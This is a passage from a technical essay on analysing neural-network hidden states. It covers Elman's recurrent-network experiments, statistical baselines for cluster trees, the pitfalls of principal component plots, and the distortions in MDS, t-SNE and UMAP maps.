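| see | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

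Each row is a vector, so the rows can be clustered like hidden states. Boy and girl are 0.07 apart, chase and see are 0.07 apart, and every noun is about 1.0 from every verb. The resulting tree has the same two branches as the tree of hidden states, but making it required only counting.

In *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chater and Conkey (1992) revisited Elman's word experiment by training a simple recurrent network with 150 hidden units on the same kind of sentences. They clustered its states in three ways. Averaging the states after each word, as Elman had, separated nouns from verbs poorly. Averaging the states just before each word worked much better, and so did averaging the change in state that each word caused. They then built a tree directly from the next-word probabilities and found it very similar to the tree from the states after each word. The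 other two trees also resembled trees built from such statistics.

The second method's success is less surprising than it looks, because the average state just before a word is the m_w of Plate's objection, which can group words by category even with random weights. The match between the network's tree and the statistical tree also needs some caution. Chater and Conkey judged it by eye. Their network's error against the true probabilities was 0.2, nearly four times Elman's, so a more accurate network might have produced a different tree.

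Finch and Chater (1992), in *Bootstrapping Syntactic Categories*, applied the counting method to 40 million words of real English from internet newsgroups. For each of the 1,000 most common words, they counted how often each of 150 very common words appeared one or two places before or after it, which gave 600 counts per word. They compared words by rank correlation and clustered them. After they set aside a few items with no clear category, such as "edu", fewer than 5 per cent of the words were on a branch with the wrong label. They labelled each branch by its most common category, which makes the result look somewhat better. Still, an SRN of that time could not have learned from text on this scale, and Finch and Chater questioned how much the network contributed to the statistical analysis even in the small experiments.

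Thornton (1994) drew the stronger conclusion in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation* that such cluster analyses primarily describe the statistics of the training environment, not the network. This goes too far if the network had to learn those statistics. When a trained network's tree matches the counts and an untrained network's tree does not, the match is evidence of what the network has learned, but not that it has learned anything beyond the counts, such as an abstract category of noun.

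### Structure that exceeds the baselines

The best reply to Kolen is to look for groups that neither recent inputs nor simple counts would produce. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues give two good examples, both from the Reber grammar. Kolen describes them as attributing the clusters to training, but they attribute the grouping by preceding letters to the recurrent architecture, not the learning algorithm.

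The first example is an SRN with three hidden units, trained on 200,000 strings. Its tree grouped the states by grammar node, whatever the latest letter. Strings ending in TX and strings ending in VP, for example, lead to the same node. Contraction explains why the TX states are close together and why the VP states are close together, but the two sets are near each other because they share a prediction. A network with 15 hidden units learned the grammar just as well, but its tree split several nodes according to the letter that led there. A larger network has room in its state space to keep such differences, so its tree may not show what it has learned.

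The second example depends on an input six steps back. A 15-unit network was trained on 21 strings of at most eight letters. After TSSXXV, the next letter can be P or V, but after TSSSXXV only V keeps the string within eight letters. The two sequences share their last five letters, but the network's outputs for P and V were 0.54 and 0.48 after TSSXXV, and 0.02 and 0.97 after TSSSXXV. Calculated from the printed activations, the two hidden states are 0.53 apart. If c were 0.5, they could be at most 0.12 apart. Even at 0.56, which is typical for 15 units with random weights between −0.5 and 0.5, the limit would be 0.21, so training had given the network a longer memory than such weights allow.

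Training can remove existing structure as well as add to it. On a smaller version of the grammar, the untrained states differed according to the preceding letters. After 100 passes through the training strings, these differences had almost disappeared, and letters with similar successors had moved closer together. The network learned to ignore the context before it learned to use it, because the states fed back to it kept changing as its weights changed.

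### A procedure for testing a map

These comparisons can be combined into a routine check:

1. **Fix the analysis.** Choose the distance measure, the linkage, the labels and a score, such as the silhouette, before looking at any tree.
2. **Use random weights.** Run the same inputs through about twenty untrained copies of the network, with different random weights drawn from the range used for training. If a trained network has a silhouette of 0.79 and its untrained copies have silhouettes between 0.70 and 0.80, the score is no evidence of learning. Repeat this with larger random weights, which tend to preserve more of the preceding inputs.
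3. **Shuffle the test sequence.** Run the words through the trained network in random order. Every word then has the same average state before it, apart from sampling error, so the average states after the words can differ only because of the input weights U. If nouns and verbs still separate, and they don't in the untrained copies, training put the distinction into U. If the separation disappears, it depended on context, and the other controls have to show whether it was learned.
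4. **Shuffle the training sequence.** Train a second network on the words in random order, then test it on the original sentences. It has had the same words equally often but no word order to learn from. Groups that appear in both networks do not require knowledge of word order.
5. **Use raw statistics.** Build one dissimilarity matrix from next-word proportions and another from the last few inputs, and correlate their entries with those of the network's matrix. This is more reliable than comparing trees by eye.
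6. **Match the recent inputs.** Find pairs of tokens that share their last five inputs but require different predictions, and pairs with different recent inputs that require the same prediction. Relative to the average distance in each network, learning should move the first kind of pair further apart than in the untrained copies and bring the second kind closer together.

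## Principal components and paths through state space

A dendrogram shows neither the direction from one state to another nor the order in which the network visits them. Elman wanted to follow the state as the network read a sentence, but his next network had 70 hidden units, too many dimensions to plot directly. He used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the states vary most, and plotted the path along one or two of these directions at a time.

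### Finding the components

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe the method as creating new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. For hidden states it has four steps:

1. Subtract the average state h̄ from every state, so that the cloud of points is centred on the origin.
2. Form the covariance matrix, C = (1/N) Σ (h_i − h̄)(h_i − h̄)ᵀ, where the sum runs over the N states. Each entry is the average product of two units' centred activations, and the diagonal holds the units' variances.
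3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions v_k that C stretches without turning: C v_k = λ_k v_k. The eigenvalue λ_k is the variance of the states along v_k. Rank the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, largest first.
4. Project each state onto the chosen directions. Its score on component k is v_k · (h − h̄).

The four toy words have an average of (0.5, 0.525). Subtracting it moves boy to (0.4, −0.325), girl to (0.3, −0.225), chase to (−0.4, 0.375) and see to (−0.3, 0.175). The two units have variances of 0.125 and 0.082. Their covariance is −0.100, because the first unit is high when the second is low. The eigenvalues are 0.2057 and 0.0011, so the first component holds 99.4 per cent of the variance. It points along (0.78, −0.63), and the second lies at right angles to it. The scores are:

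| | boy | girl | see | chase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0.52 | 0.37 | −0.34 | −0.55 |
| Component 2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

The first row alone separates the nouns from the verbs. The signs are arbitrary because −v_k is an eigenvector whenever v_k is, so "left" and "up" have no inherent meaning on a plot of components.

Keeping all the components only rotates the axes, which leaves every Euclidean distance the same. Dropping some components can shorten distances but never lengthen them. For example, chase and see are 0.22 apart in the full space but 0.20 apart along the first component. Two states are therefore at least as far apart in the state space as they are in a plot, but states that coincide in the plot may differ along a component it omits.

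PCA is also sensitive to dimensions with a much larger scale than the others. If the toy words had the third unit from the earlier example, with activations of 50, 10, 48 and 12, the first component would account for more than 99.9 per cent of the variance and would put boy next to chase.

### Elman's sentences with relative clauses

Elman's 1990 network processed sentences of two or three words. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) used sentences that contain other clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had doubted that a network's activations could represent how the parts of a sentence fit together as well as which parts are present. The tree of word classes did not resolve this doubt, because a word's role depends on the sentence. "Window" is always a noun, but it is the object in "the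 boy broke the window" and the subject in "the window broke".

The vocabulary had 23 words: eight common nouns, the names John and Mary, twelve verb forms and "who". A full stop ended each sentence. (Elman counts 23 items including the full stop, but his table lists 24.) A small grammar generated the sentences, and it made three demands on the network:

- Verbs agree with their subjects, as in "boy chases" and "boys chase".
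- "Chase" and "feed" need an object, "see" and "hear" may have one, and "walk" and "live" never do.
- Both rules also apply across relative clauses. In "dog who boys feed sees girl", the verb "sees" agrees with "dog", although "boys" and "feed" come in between. "Feed" has no noun after it because its object, "dog", has already appeared.

Relative clauses could contain further relative clauses, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear". The training data had no labels for number, word class or grammatical role, so the network could learn them only from word order.

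The network was an SRN with 70 hidden units and two extra layers of 10 units each. The diagram in Elman's preprint shows one extra layer between the 26 input units and the hidden layer, and the other between the hidden layer and the 26 output units. The prediction at each step therefore depends on only ten weighted sums of the hidden activations. The state can move in at least 60 of its 70 dimensions without changing the current prediction, although the movement may affect later ones.

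In pilot runs the network failed to learn when it received the full range of sentences from the start. Elman therefore trained it in four phases, each with five passes through a new set of 10,000 sentences:

| Phase | Sentences with relative clauses | Mean length, with full stop | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3.46 | 4 |
| 2 | 25% | 3.92 | 13 |
| 3 | 50% | 4.38 | 13 |
| 4 | 75% | 6.02 | 16 |

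He then froze the weights and tested the network on new sentences of the phase 4 kind. As in 1990, he compared its outputs with the probability of each next word, given the sentence so far. The error was 0.177, against 12.45 before training and 1.92 for a network that activates all its outputs equally. The mean cosine was 0.852, with a standard deviation of 0.259.

That standard deviation is large for a measure that cannot exceed 1, and it implies that at least some predictions had a cosine of 0.40 or lower. Some of these low values may not be due to errors by the network. If Elman again counted what followed each identical sentence beginning, many long beginnings would have occurred only once, and the one word that followed would have been given a probability of 1. A network that correctly gave all ten nouns an equal chance would then have a cosine of only 0.32.

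Elman also printed the outputs for a few sentences, which he describes as representative. After "boy", the network activated singular verbs and "who", and after "boys", plural verbs and "who". After "boy lives" it predicted a full stop, after "boy chases" a noun, and after "boy sees" either. The hardest case was "boys who Mary chases", where the next word should be a plural verb to agree with "boys". The network predicted a main verb there and not an object for "chases". (Elman's text says that the verb should be singular, evidently a slip.)

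### Following the number of the subject

To find out how the network did this, Elman ran the training set through it, saved the hidden states and computed their 70 principal components. He then plotted the states for a few sentences along some of these components. Such a plot shows the state's trajectory, which is the sequence of points it moves through word by word.

His first comparison used "boys hear boys" and "boy hears boys". On a plot of component 2 against time, the two trajectories differ slightly after the first word and converge after the verb. From then on, the subject's number doesn't affect which words the grammar allows.

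The second comparison is more informative, because the network must remember the number for longer:

- boy who boys chase chases boy
- boys who boys chase chase boy

Here the trajectories stay apart along component 2 through "who boys chase" and meet only at the main verb. Neither sentence was in the training data.

A difference after the first word alone would show very little, since "boy" and "boys" are different inputs and would lead to different states in any SRN. The difference also lasts through three shared inputs, which is more informative. Shared inputs tend to bring states together, and if each halved the distance, only an eighth of it would be left before the main verb. But an eighth could still be visible on a plot, and Elman gives neither the distances nor results from an untrained network for comparison. The convergence at the main verb is harder to attribute to the architecture,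 because the states move together, at least along this component, even though the two sentences receive different inputs there, "chases" and "chase".

### Verb types and embedded clauses

To compare three types of verb, Elman plotted component 1 against component 3 for "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy". The subject nouns were in the upper right and the object nouns were below them, so the position of "boy" depended on its role. The three verbs were also in different positions, which Elman interpreted as a systematic displacement according to whether they take an object. Component 4, which he did not plot, separated nouns from verbs.

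The evidence about the verbs is weak because the plot has only one verb of each type. Three different words would occupy three different places even if the network had learned nothing about direct objects. Adding "boy feeds boy", "boy hears boy" and "boy lives" would test whether the components reflect verb type. If they do, "feeds" should be near "chases", "hears" near "sees" and "lives" near "walks".

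For embedding, Elman used components 1 and 11 and four sentences:

- boy chases boy
- boy chases boy who chases boy
- boy who chases boy chases boy
- boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy

In the simple sentence, the state starts at the lower left for the subject, moves up and to the left for the verb, and ends near the upper middle for the object. The main clauses of the other sentences follow the same path. Each relative clause repeats the shape of this path, but further to the left, slightly lower, and closer to the noun it modifies. A second relative clause inside the first is displaced again. Elman reports that all sentences of the same grammatical form gave this pattern, and concludes that the displacement encodes depth of embedding.

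The encoding of depth got worse after about three levels. This mattered most for clauses in the middle of a sentence, where the network must return to an earlier subject to get the agreement right. It mattered less in the last of the four sentences, where each new clause comes at the end, so the network never has to return to an earlier subject and doesn't need to track depth. The two relative clauses in that sentence still had different trajectories. Elman compares this with the Reber grammar network of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, which also kept differences that its predictions did not require.

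An untrained network might produce a similar pattern. In the last sentence, the words "who chases boy" appear twice in a row. If the update were linear, the difference between the states at corresponding words of the two clauses would be what remained of an earlier difference after three more steps. The second clause would then look like a displaced copy of the first. If each step halved distances, the displacement between successive copies would shrink to an eighth with each further clause, so it would fade after a few levels even though the network had not learned to encode depth. It would be better evidence of learning if the network used the displacement to choose between "chases" and "chase" when it returned to the main clause.

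Elman drew a broader conclusion about language from these plots. He compared words to the numbers of a combination lock, each of which moves the lock into a new state, with an effect that depends on the numbers before it. On this view, a word has no fixed representation that a listener retrieves and slots into a sentence. (What makes the state follow one path and not another is a question about the network's fixed points.)

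### Choosing what to plot

Each of the first ten components explains at least as much variance as component 11, so component 11 can explain at most one eleventh of the total, about 9 per cent, and usually explains far less. Elman would have missed the pattern of embedding if he had plotted only the first two components. A low-ranking component can carry the structure of interest because variance is a poor guide to what the network uses.

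The same thing can happen in much newer systems. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) examined COCONUT, a method in which a language model feeds its hidden vectors back to itself instead of writing out its intermediate steps. In a plot of the first two components, early steps lie below late ones, but the average paths for correct and incorrect answers overlap. The plot therefore shows the step number, which was already known. Correct and incorrect runs could still differ along a lower-variance component.

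But searching the lower components will also turn up some attractive patterns by chance, because 70 components give 70 × 69 / 2 = 2,415 pairs to plot. Suppose four singular and four plural sentences have random scores on every component, so that the states contain no information about number. A single component has a 1 in 35 chance of putting all the singular sentences on one side and all the plural sentences on the other, so about two of the 70 components would separate them perfectly. In a plot of two components, a straight line can divide the eight points into two groups of four in at least 4 of the 35 possible ways, if no three points lie on one line. On average, at least 276 of the 2,415 plots would therefore show a clean separation.

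Elman says that he found component 2 by examining the trajectories along various dimensions, but he does not say how many. Two of the four sentences he plotted along it were new to the network, so the pattern is not confined to sentences from the training data. But he chose the component by looking at the trajectories of all four sentences, so the two new ones do not independently test that choice. He partly addresses this concern by reporting that all sentences of the same form gave the embedding pattern, though he gives no count or measure.

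A stricter test would use one set of sentences to choose the component and a threshold on it, then apply both unchanged to a second set with different nouns and verbs. It would measure how often the score just before the main verb falls on the correct side of the threshold. Guessing would be right half the time. With ten singular and ten plural sentences in the second set, a random component would separate them perfectly less than once in 90,000 tries.

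Measuring the difference without the plot also helps. *Representations in Motion* (2026), which studies activations across the layers of a language model, uses PCA only for its pictures and computes all its cosines in the full activation space. *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026), a guide to analysing electrical and magnetic recordings of the brain, computes the distance between two conditions at each moment, which shows when they separate and by how much. It warns that separation on a plot is not enough evidence of a meaningful effect. For Elman's two sentences, the equivalent would be to compute the distance between their states after each word and compare it with the same measurement in untrained networks.

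Elman pointed out that PCA is linear. The network may combine the components nonlinearly at the next step, in which case the plots give an incomplete picture of the computation. For example, suppose one component records whether the first of two bits was 1, another records the second bit, and the correct output is 1 if the bits differ. The four combinations form the corners of a square, and corners with the same output are diagonally opposite. No single direction separates the two outputs, so examining the components one by one would reveal nothing about the answer.

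PCA also uses only the variances and covariances. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) illustrates this with three sets of points that have the same principal components: an ordinary oval cloud, a set of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

### Smooth curves from random steps

Plots of trajectories carry a further risk, because PCA can turn noise into smooth curves. In a random walk, each state is the previous state plus a random step:

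x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to such a walk when it has many steps and the space has many more dimensions than that. Over n steps, the score on component k follows a cosine,

z_k(t) = A_k cos(πkt/n)

where A_k sets its size. The component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²), which gives 61 per cent for the first component, 15 per cent for the second and 7 per cent for the third. When they simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves matched the formula almost exactly.

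Plotting component 2 against component 1 then gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1. Other pairs of components give other Lissajous curves. A reader who did not know this might take a clean curve, and two components that explain 76 per cent of the variance, as a sign of simple, orderly dynamics.

In a space with very many dimensions, random steps are almost at right angles to each other, so their squared lengths add up. The squared distance between the states at times s and t is therefore close to |s − t| times the average squared length of a step. This gives every such walk nearly the same dissimilarity matrix. Since the distances determine the component scores apart from their signs, every walk also gives nearly the same plot of the components. The first component runs from the beginning of the walk to the end, where the states are farthest apart. The second must be uncorrelated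 with the first, and it captures the most remaining variance by separating the middle of the walk from the two ends.

The parabola turns halfway through the recording, which could look like the moment when a network switches from one kind of processing to another. One check is to repeat the analysis on only the first half of the recording. In a random walk, the turning point moves to the middle of that half, whereas a turning point caused by a real event would stay at its original time.

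Hidden states are rarely a pure random walk, because most networks forget. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed a walk that shrinks towards the origin at every step:

x_t = (1 − α) x_{t−1} + ξ_t

This is a linear contraction with c = 1 − α and random inputs. It behaves like an ordinary random walk for roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps and then wanders at a fixed average distance from the origin. With c = 0.99, as in some state-space models, the random-walk phase lasts about 50 steps, so a plot of 30 steps could show a convincing parabola. With c = 0.5, the random-walk phase lasts little more than one step. In their simulations of 1,000 steps, the curves were almost perfect at α = 0.0001 and unrecognisable at α = 0.1.

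Elman's plots are unlikely to show this artefact. He computed the components from the whole training set, which in phase 4 had about 60,000 tokens, rather than from the few words of the plotted sentence. There were also far more states than dimensions, the reverse of what the proof requires. The risk is greater when someone computes the components from one long, slowly changing trajectory.

### Oscillations in data that do not oscillate

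Random walks are one case of a more general problem, which Shinn described in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). Dyer and Kording explain in their commentary on the paper that principal components can oscillate when the data are merely smooth in time or space, or when they contain the same brief signal with different delays.

Smooth activity can make component scores trace waves over time. Suppose many hidden units each carry independent, slowly varying noise. If we multiply each unit's activations at two times and add the products over all the units, the sum depends mainly on how far apart the two times are. The table of these sums for every pair of times therefore has nearly constant diagonals, and over a long recording its eigenvectors are close to sines and cosines. These eigenvectors are the curves that the component scores trace over time. Slow noise has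 most of its variance at low frequencies, so the first components trace the slowest waves.

Delays have a different effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same bump-shaped signal z(t), but with a small time shift τ_i for neuron i:

y_i(t) = a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

The time shifts add components to the one that would otherwise describe everything. The added components resemble the slope of the bump, z′, and then the slope of that slope. The slope is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so it looks like one cycle of a wave, and the next component looks like a faster wave. In the brain recordings, such shifts can arise because researchers combine neurons from different sessions. A program can remove that source of error by saving the activity of all the units in a network at the same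 moment. Some units may still respond later than others, however, and these real delays can produce wave-like components even though nothing oscillates.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes how to recognise phantom oscillations: each principal component has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies explain more variance. The paper uses this to defend its own plots of the vectors that a network learned for the number of protons in an atomic nucleus. Those vectors separate even numbers from odd ones, a pattern that smooth noise would not produce.

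### Surrogate data

A more systematic check uses surrogate data, artificial states that share some properties of the real ones but lack the structure in question. If the surrogates give the same picture, it is not evidence for that structure.

The easiest surrogate is a poor one. Shuffling the order of the saved states leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, so the components and their shares of the variance stay exactly the same. The path between the points becomes jagged, but any slowly changing data would look smoother than that. *Monte Carlo SSA* addresses the same weakness in tests for oscillations in time series. Instead of comparing the data only with white noise, whose values are independent of each other, it uses coloured noise, in which they can be correlated over time. Several surrogates are possible for hidden states:

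| Surrogate | What it keeps | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk with the real step lengths in random order and random directions | the sizes of the steps | curves and high variance shares that come from adding up steps |
| Noise that decays towards the mean, fitted to the real states | the variance and the smoothness | apparent oscillations |
| The same signal in every unit, with the real delays | the shape and timing of the response | waves that come from delays |
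| Untrained network with the same inputs | the architecture and the sequence | paths that do not depend on learning |

*Progressive Cramming* (2026) applied the random-walk surrogate in a study of how language models compress text into vectors. It counted the components needed to hold 99 per cent of a trajectory's variance. For a model with 135 million weights, the real trajectories needed 13.1 on average and the surrogates 14.7. For one with 360 million, the numbers were 15.3 and 18.3. Needing only 13 components is therefore not by itself evidence of a surprisingly simple path, since random steps of the same sizes needed almost the same number. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the real trajectories needed 82.8 components and the surrogates only 51.3, so the random walk did not account for that result.

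Testing the components on new sequences is another check on noise. The components of one random walk are unrelated to those of another, so in a space with 150 dimensions, the top two components of the first walk would account on average for only 2/150, or 1.3 per cent, of the variance of the second. If the components computed from one set of sentences still account for most of the variance in another set, the states vary along shared directions, which accumulated noise would not produce. An untrained network could also pass this test, because its weights favour some directions over others, so the untrained control is still needed.

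A curve that matches a random walk may still contain real information, but the plot alone cannot show whether it does. A comment on the forum post *the purposeful drunkard* notes that when a process develops in stages, the second component tends to turn at the midpoint of the development, even if that is far from the middle of the recording. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which plots training this way, treats the trend in its curves as meaningful only because it agrees with a separate measurement, the models' error on inputs unlike their training data.

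## Two-dimensional maps made by MDS, t-SNE and UMAP

A plot of two principal components leaves out every other direction in the state space. In a two-dimensional map made by MDS, t-SNE or UMAP, all the directions can influence where a state is placed. But a two-dimensional map can rarely show all the distances between hidden states without distorting some of them.

A two-dimensional map cannot preserve the distances among four states that are all exactly 1 apart. In three dimensions, they form a regular tetrahedron. On a page, three of them can form an equilateral triangle, but no position for the fourth is 1 away from all the others. Any four points on a page include three that form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the longest distance among the four is at least √2 times the shortest. When 29 equidistant states are mapped onto a page, the longest distance is more than four times the shortest.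 A 150-dimensional space can contain 151 equidistant states, and states with random activations are nearly equidistant.

### Multidimensional scaling

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from the dissimilarity matrix. It gives each state i a point y_i on the page and moves the points until their distances match the entries d_ij as well as possible. A common measure of the mismatch is the stress,

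stress = √( Σ (d_ij − ‖y_i − y_j‖)² / Σ d_ij² )

where both sums run over all pairs. For the four equidistant states, the best layout is a square with sides of 0.85 and diagonals of 1.21, which has a stress of 0.17. Three different squares are equally good, because any of the other three states can be opposite the first. Someone who saw only one of these squares might conclude that the first state is more like its two neighbours than like the state opposite, although the data give no reason to think so.

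With Euclidean distances, a variant called classical MDS gives the same plot as the first two principal components. MDS also accepts other distances, including distances between whole networks.

If an MDS map has low stress, its larger distances are roughly accurate. Small distances are less reliable because an error of 0.1 adds as much to the stress for two states 0.2 apart as for two states 5 apart. MDS may therefore scramble close neighbours to fit the long distances.

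### t-SNE

T-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) gives up the long distances and tries to keep near points near. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced it in 2008 in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It works as follows:

1. Centre a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve of width σ_i on each state i, and use it to give every other state j a probability of being i's neighbour: p_{j|i} = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖h_i − h_k‖² / 2σ_i²).
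2. Adjust each σ_i until these probabilities have the perplexity that the user has chosen. Perplexity is 2 raised to the entropy of the probabilities, and it is roughly the number of neighbours that share them. Then combine the two directions, p_ij = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}) / 2n, where n is the number of states.
3. Compute similarities on the map from a Student-t curve: q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹.
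4. Move the points to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij), which is 0 only if the two sets of similarities are the same.

In the toy example, a curve of width 0.5 centred on "boy" gives "girl" a probability of 74 per cent, "see" 18 per cent and "chase" 8 per cent, for a perplexity of 2.1. Reducing the width to 0.3 raises "girl" to 98 per cent and lowers the perplexity to 1.1. Every state must have the same perplexity, so a state in a crowded region gets a narrow curve and an isolated one gets a wide curve. This largely removes differences in density before the map is drawn.

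The Student-t curve falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian. If we ignore the sums in the denominators, a similarity of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of 2.1 under exp(−d²) but 9.9 under 1/(1 + d²). The slower falloff makes room on the page for points that would otherwise crowd together, but it also turns moderate differences into wide gaps.

The t-SNE loss mainly discourages separating true neighbours. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01 adds 0.23 to the loss, while a pair with the values reversed adds −0.02 and raises the total only indirectly, by leaving less similarity for other pairs. A t-SNE map can suggest which states are near each other, but the sizes of clusters, their densities and the gaps between them are not reliable.

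### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, introduced uniform manifold approximation and projection. It links each state to its k nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight:

w_ij = exp(−max(0, d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i)

Here ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and UMAP sets σ_i so that the weights of i's links add up to log₂ k. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is, so even an isolated state has a strong link to at least one other state. UMAP then combines the weights for the two directions into v_ij = w_ij + w_ji − w_ij w_ji. For example, two weights of 0.5 give 0.75.

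On the map, the corresponding weight is u_ij = 1 / (1 + a‖y_i − y_j‖^{2b}). The constants a and b depend on a setting called min-dist, which controls how tightly points can pack together. UMAP moves the points to reduce the cross-entropy

Σ [ v_ij log(v_ij / u_ij) + (1 − v_ij) log((1 − v_ij) / (1 − u_ij)) ]

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart.

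McInnes and his co-authors argue that UMAP preserves more of the large-scale arrangement than t-SNE, but they recommend other methods when that arrangement is the main interest. They call the min-dist setting essentially aesthetic, which is a good reason not to interpret the density of a UMAP cluster. The axes have no meaning either, so UMAP, like t-SNE, is mainly useful for seeing which points are near each other. With few neighbours or small samples, UMAP can produce apparent structure from noise. They advise care below about 500 points, and Elman's data has only 29 word averages.

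### Changing the settings and the random seed

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on artificial data whose structure they knew. The original recommendation was a perplexity between 5 and 50, but no single value worked for all their examples:

| Data | What the map showed |
|---|---|
| Two clusters, one ten times as wide as the other | Clusters of about the same size |
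| Three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another | The correct spacing at perplexity 50, but equal spacing at lower values |
| The same arrangement with 200 points per cluster | The correct spacing at none of the values they tried |
| 500 random points in 100 dimensions | Distinct clumps at perplexity 2 |
| A tight group of 75 points inside a cloud 50 times as wide | The outer cloud as a ring at perplexity 50 |

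Stopping too early also produced misleading shapes. Two ordinary clusters looked like lines or even single points until the layout had settled.

The random seed sets the starting positions in a randomly initialised map. In most of their examples, different runs gave the same overall shape. The exception was a trefoil knot, a closed loop in three dimensions. At perplexity 2, two of five runs gave a circle and the other three broke the loop in different places. At perplexity 50, all five runs matched.

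UMAP also varies between runs because it randomly samples the pairs of points that it pushes apart. McInnes and colleagues compared maps of small samples with a map of the full data, a million cells with 17 measurements each. With a 5 per cent sample, UMAP had a lower error per point than t-SNE reached at any sample size. UMAP was therefore more stable on these data, but a stable method can still produce the same distortion in every run.

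### The dispute over single-cell maps

The most detailed dispute about these maps comes from biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and plot the cells with t-SNE or UMAP. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the original data. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was above 0.7, equivalent to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. Many published maps first reduce the data to about 50 principal components, and much of the loss happened at that stage. But neighbours on the map also differed from neighbours in the component space, with average distances above 0.8, or at most about 10 shared neighbours.

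The maps also distorted larger distances. Chari and Pachter ranked the cell types by their distance from each other, and the rankings on the maps had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the original rankings. The ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within groups of cells was 4 to 200 times as large on the maps as in the original data. They also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By their measures of distances between and within cell types, the elephant was about as faithful to the data as t-SNE and UMAP.

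Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but argued that these measures do not capture what biologists want from a map. A cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map predicted its type with above 90 per cent accuracy for t-SNE and UMAP, and below 62 per cent for the elephant and for a plot of two principal components. The t-SNE and UMAP maps kept between 15 and 40 per cent of each cell's true ten nearest neighbours among its ten nearest on the map, while the other two kept below 5 per cent. t-SNE and UMAP therefore lost most of the exact neighbours but usually replaced them with cells of the same type. Many of the type labels came from clustering the same data, which could have favoured these maps, but simulated data with known types gave the same result.

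This convincingly answers the elephant example, but not the objection that these maps distort distances. Lause and his co-authors agree with that objection and say that nobody should use the maps for later measurements. They recommend the maps for finding hypotheses, a use that Chari and Pachter consider counterproductive. Lause and his co-authors also note that biologists rarely use MDS, because it often fails to show the clusters.

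Lause and his colleagues also found that the silhouette score of the cell types was much higher on the maps than in the original data. They take this as a sign that the original distances suffer from having too many dimensions, but t-SNE can also raise the silhouette score of groups that are barely separate.

### How t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, trace the exaggeration to a property of the neighbour probabilities. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator in the first formula by exp(−C/2σ_i²). This factor cancels, so the probabilities and the map stay the same.

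For example, suppose the members of two groups are 1 apart within a group and 3 apart between groups. The silhouette is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the two distances to 10.05 and 10.44 and lowers the silhouette to 0.04, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps from both data sets. Bergam and his co-authors prove that any clustered data set has such an "impostor", a data set with the same possible maps but a silhouette arbitrarily close to 0. They built one for 2,638 blood cells, and its map was practically indistinguishable from the original. Adding a constant to the squared distances doesn't change the order of each point's neighbours, so the proof casts more doubt on the gaps between clusters in a map than on which points are neighbours.

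The same property can be useful. If every hidden unit has independent noise with variance s², the noise adds about 2Ds² to every squared distance in a D-dimensional space. t-SNE ignores such a constant, so it can recover groups that the noise had hidden. This may have happened in the single-cell data. The map looks the same whether t-SNE has recovered a strong difference that noise had hidden or magnified a trivial one.

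Nearly equidistant states are especially risky to map. Bergam and his colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and produced strikingly different maps by changing the squared distances by about 1 per cent. The distances in Bullinaria's reading network varied more than that, but small differences between its states could still change a map considerably.

Adding a single point can also hide real clusters. Bergam and his co-authors drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the groups. After they added one point at the overall mean, the two groups were no longer visible. In so many dimensions, points at a distance R from the mean are about √2 R from each other, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of them. Plotting word types together with tokens could rearrange a map in the same way, because the average of a word's hidden states can be closer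 to each token than the tokens are to each other.

Outliers tend to disappear in t-SNE maps. Bergam and his colleagues prove that on a finished map with many points, the gap between one point and the rest is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 map units, if the rest are less than 1 wide). In practice, the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times that width. A hidden state far outside the network's usual range could therefore look ordinary. In their tests, UMAP had similar problems with nearly equidistant points, though adding one point affected it less than t-SNE.

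### Checking a map

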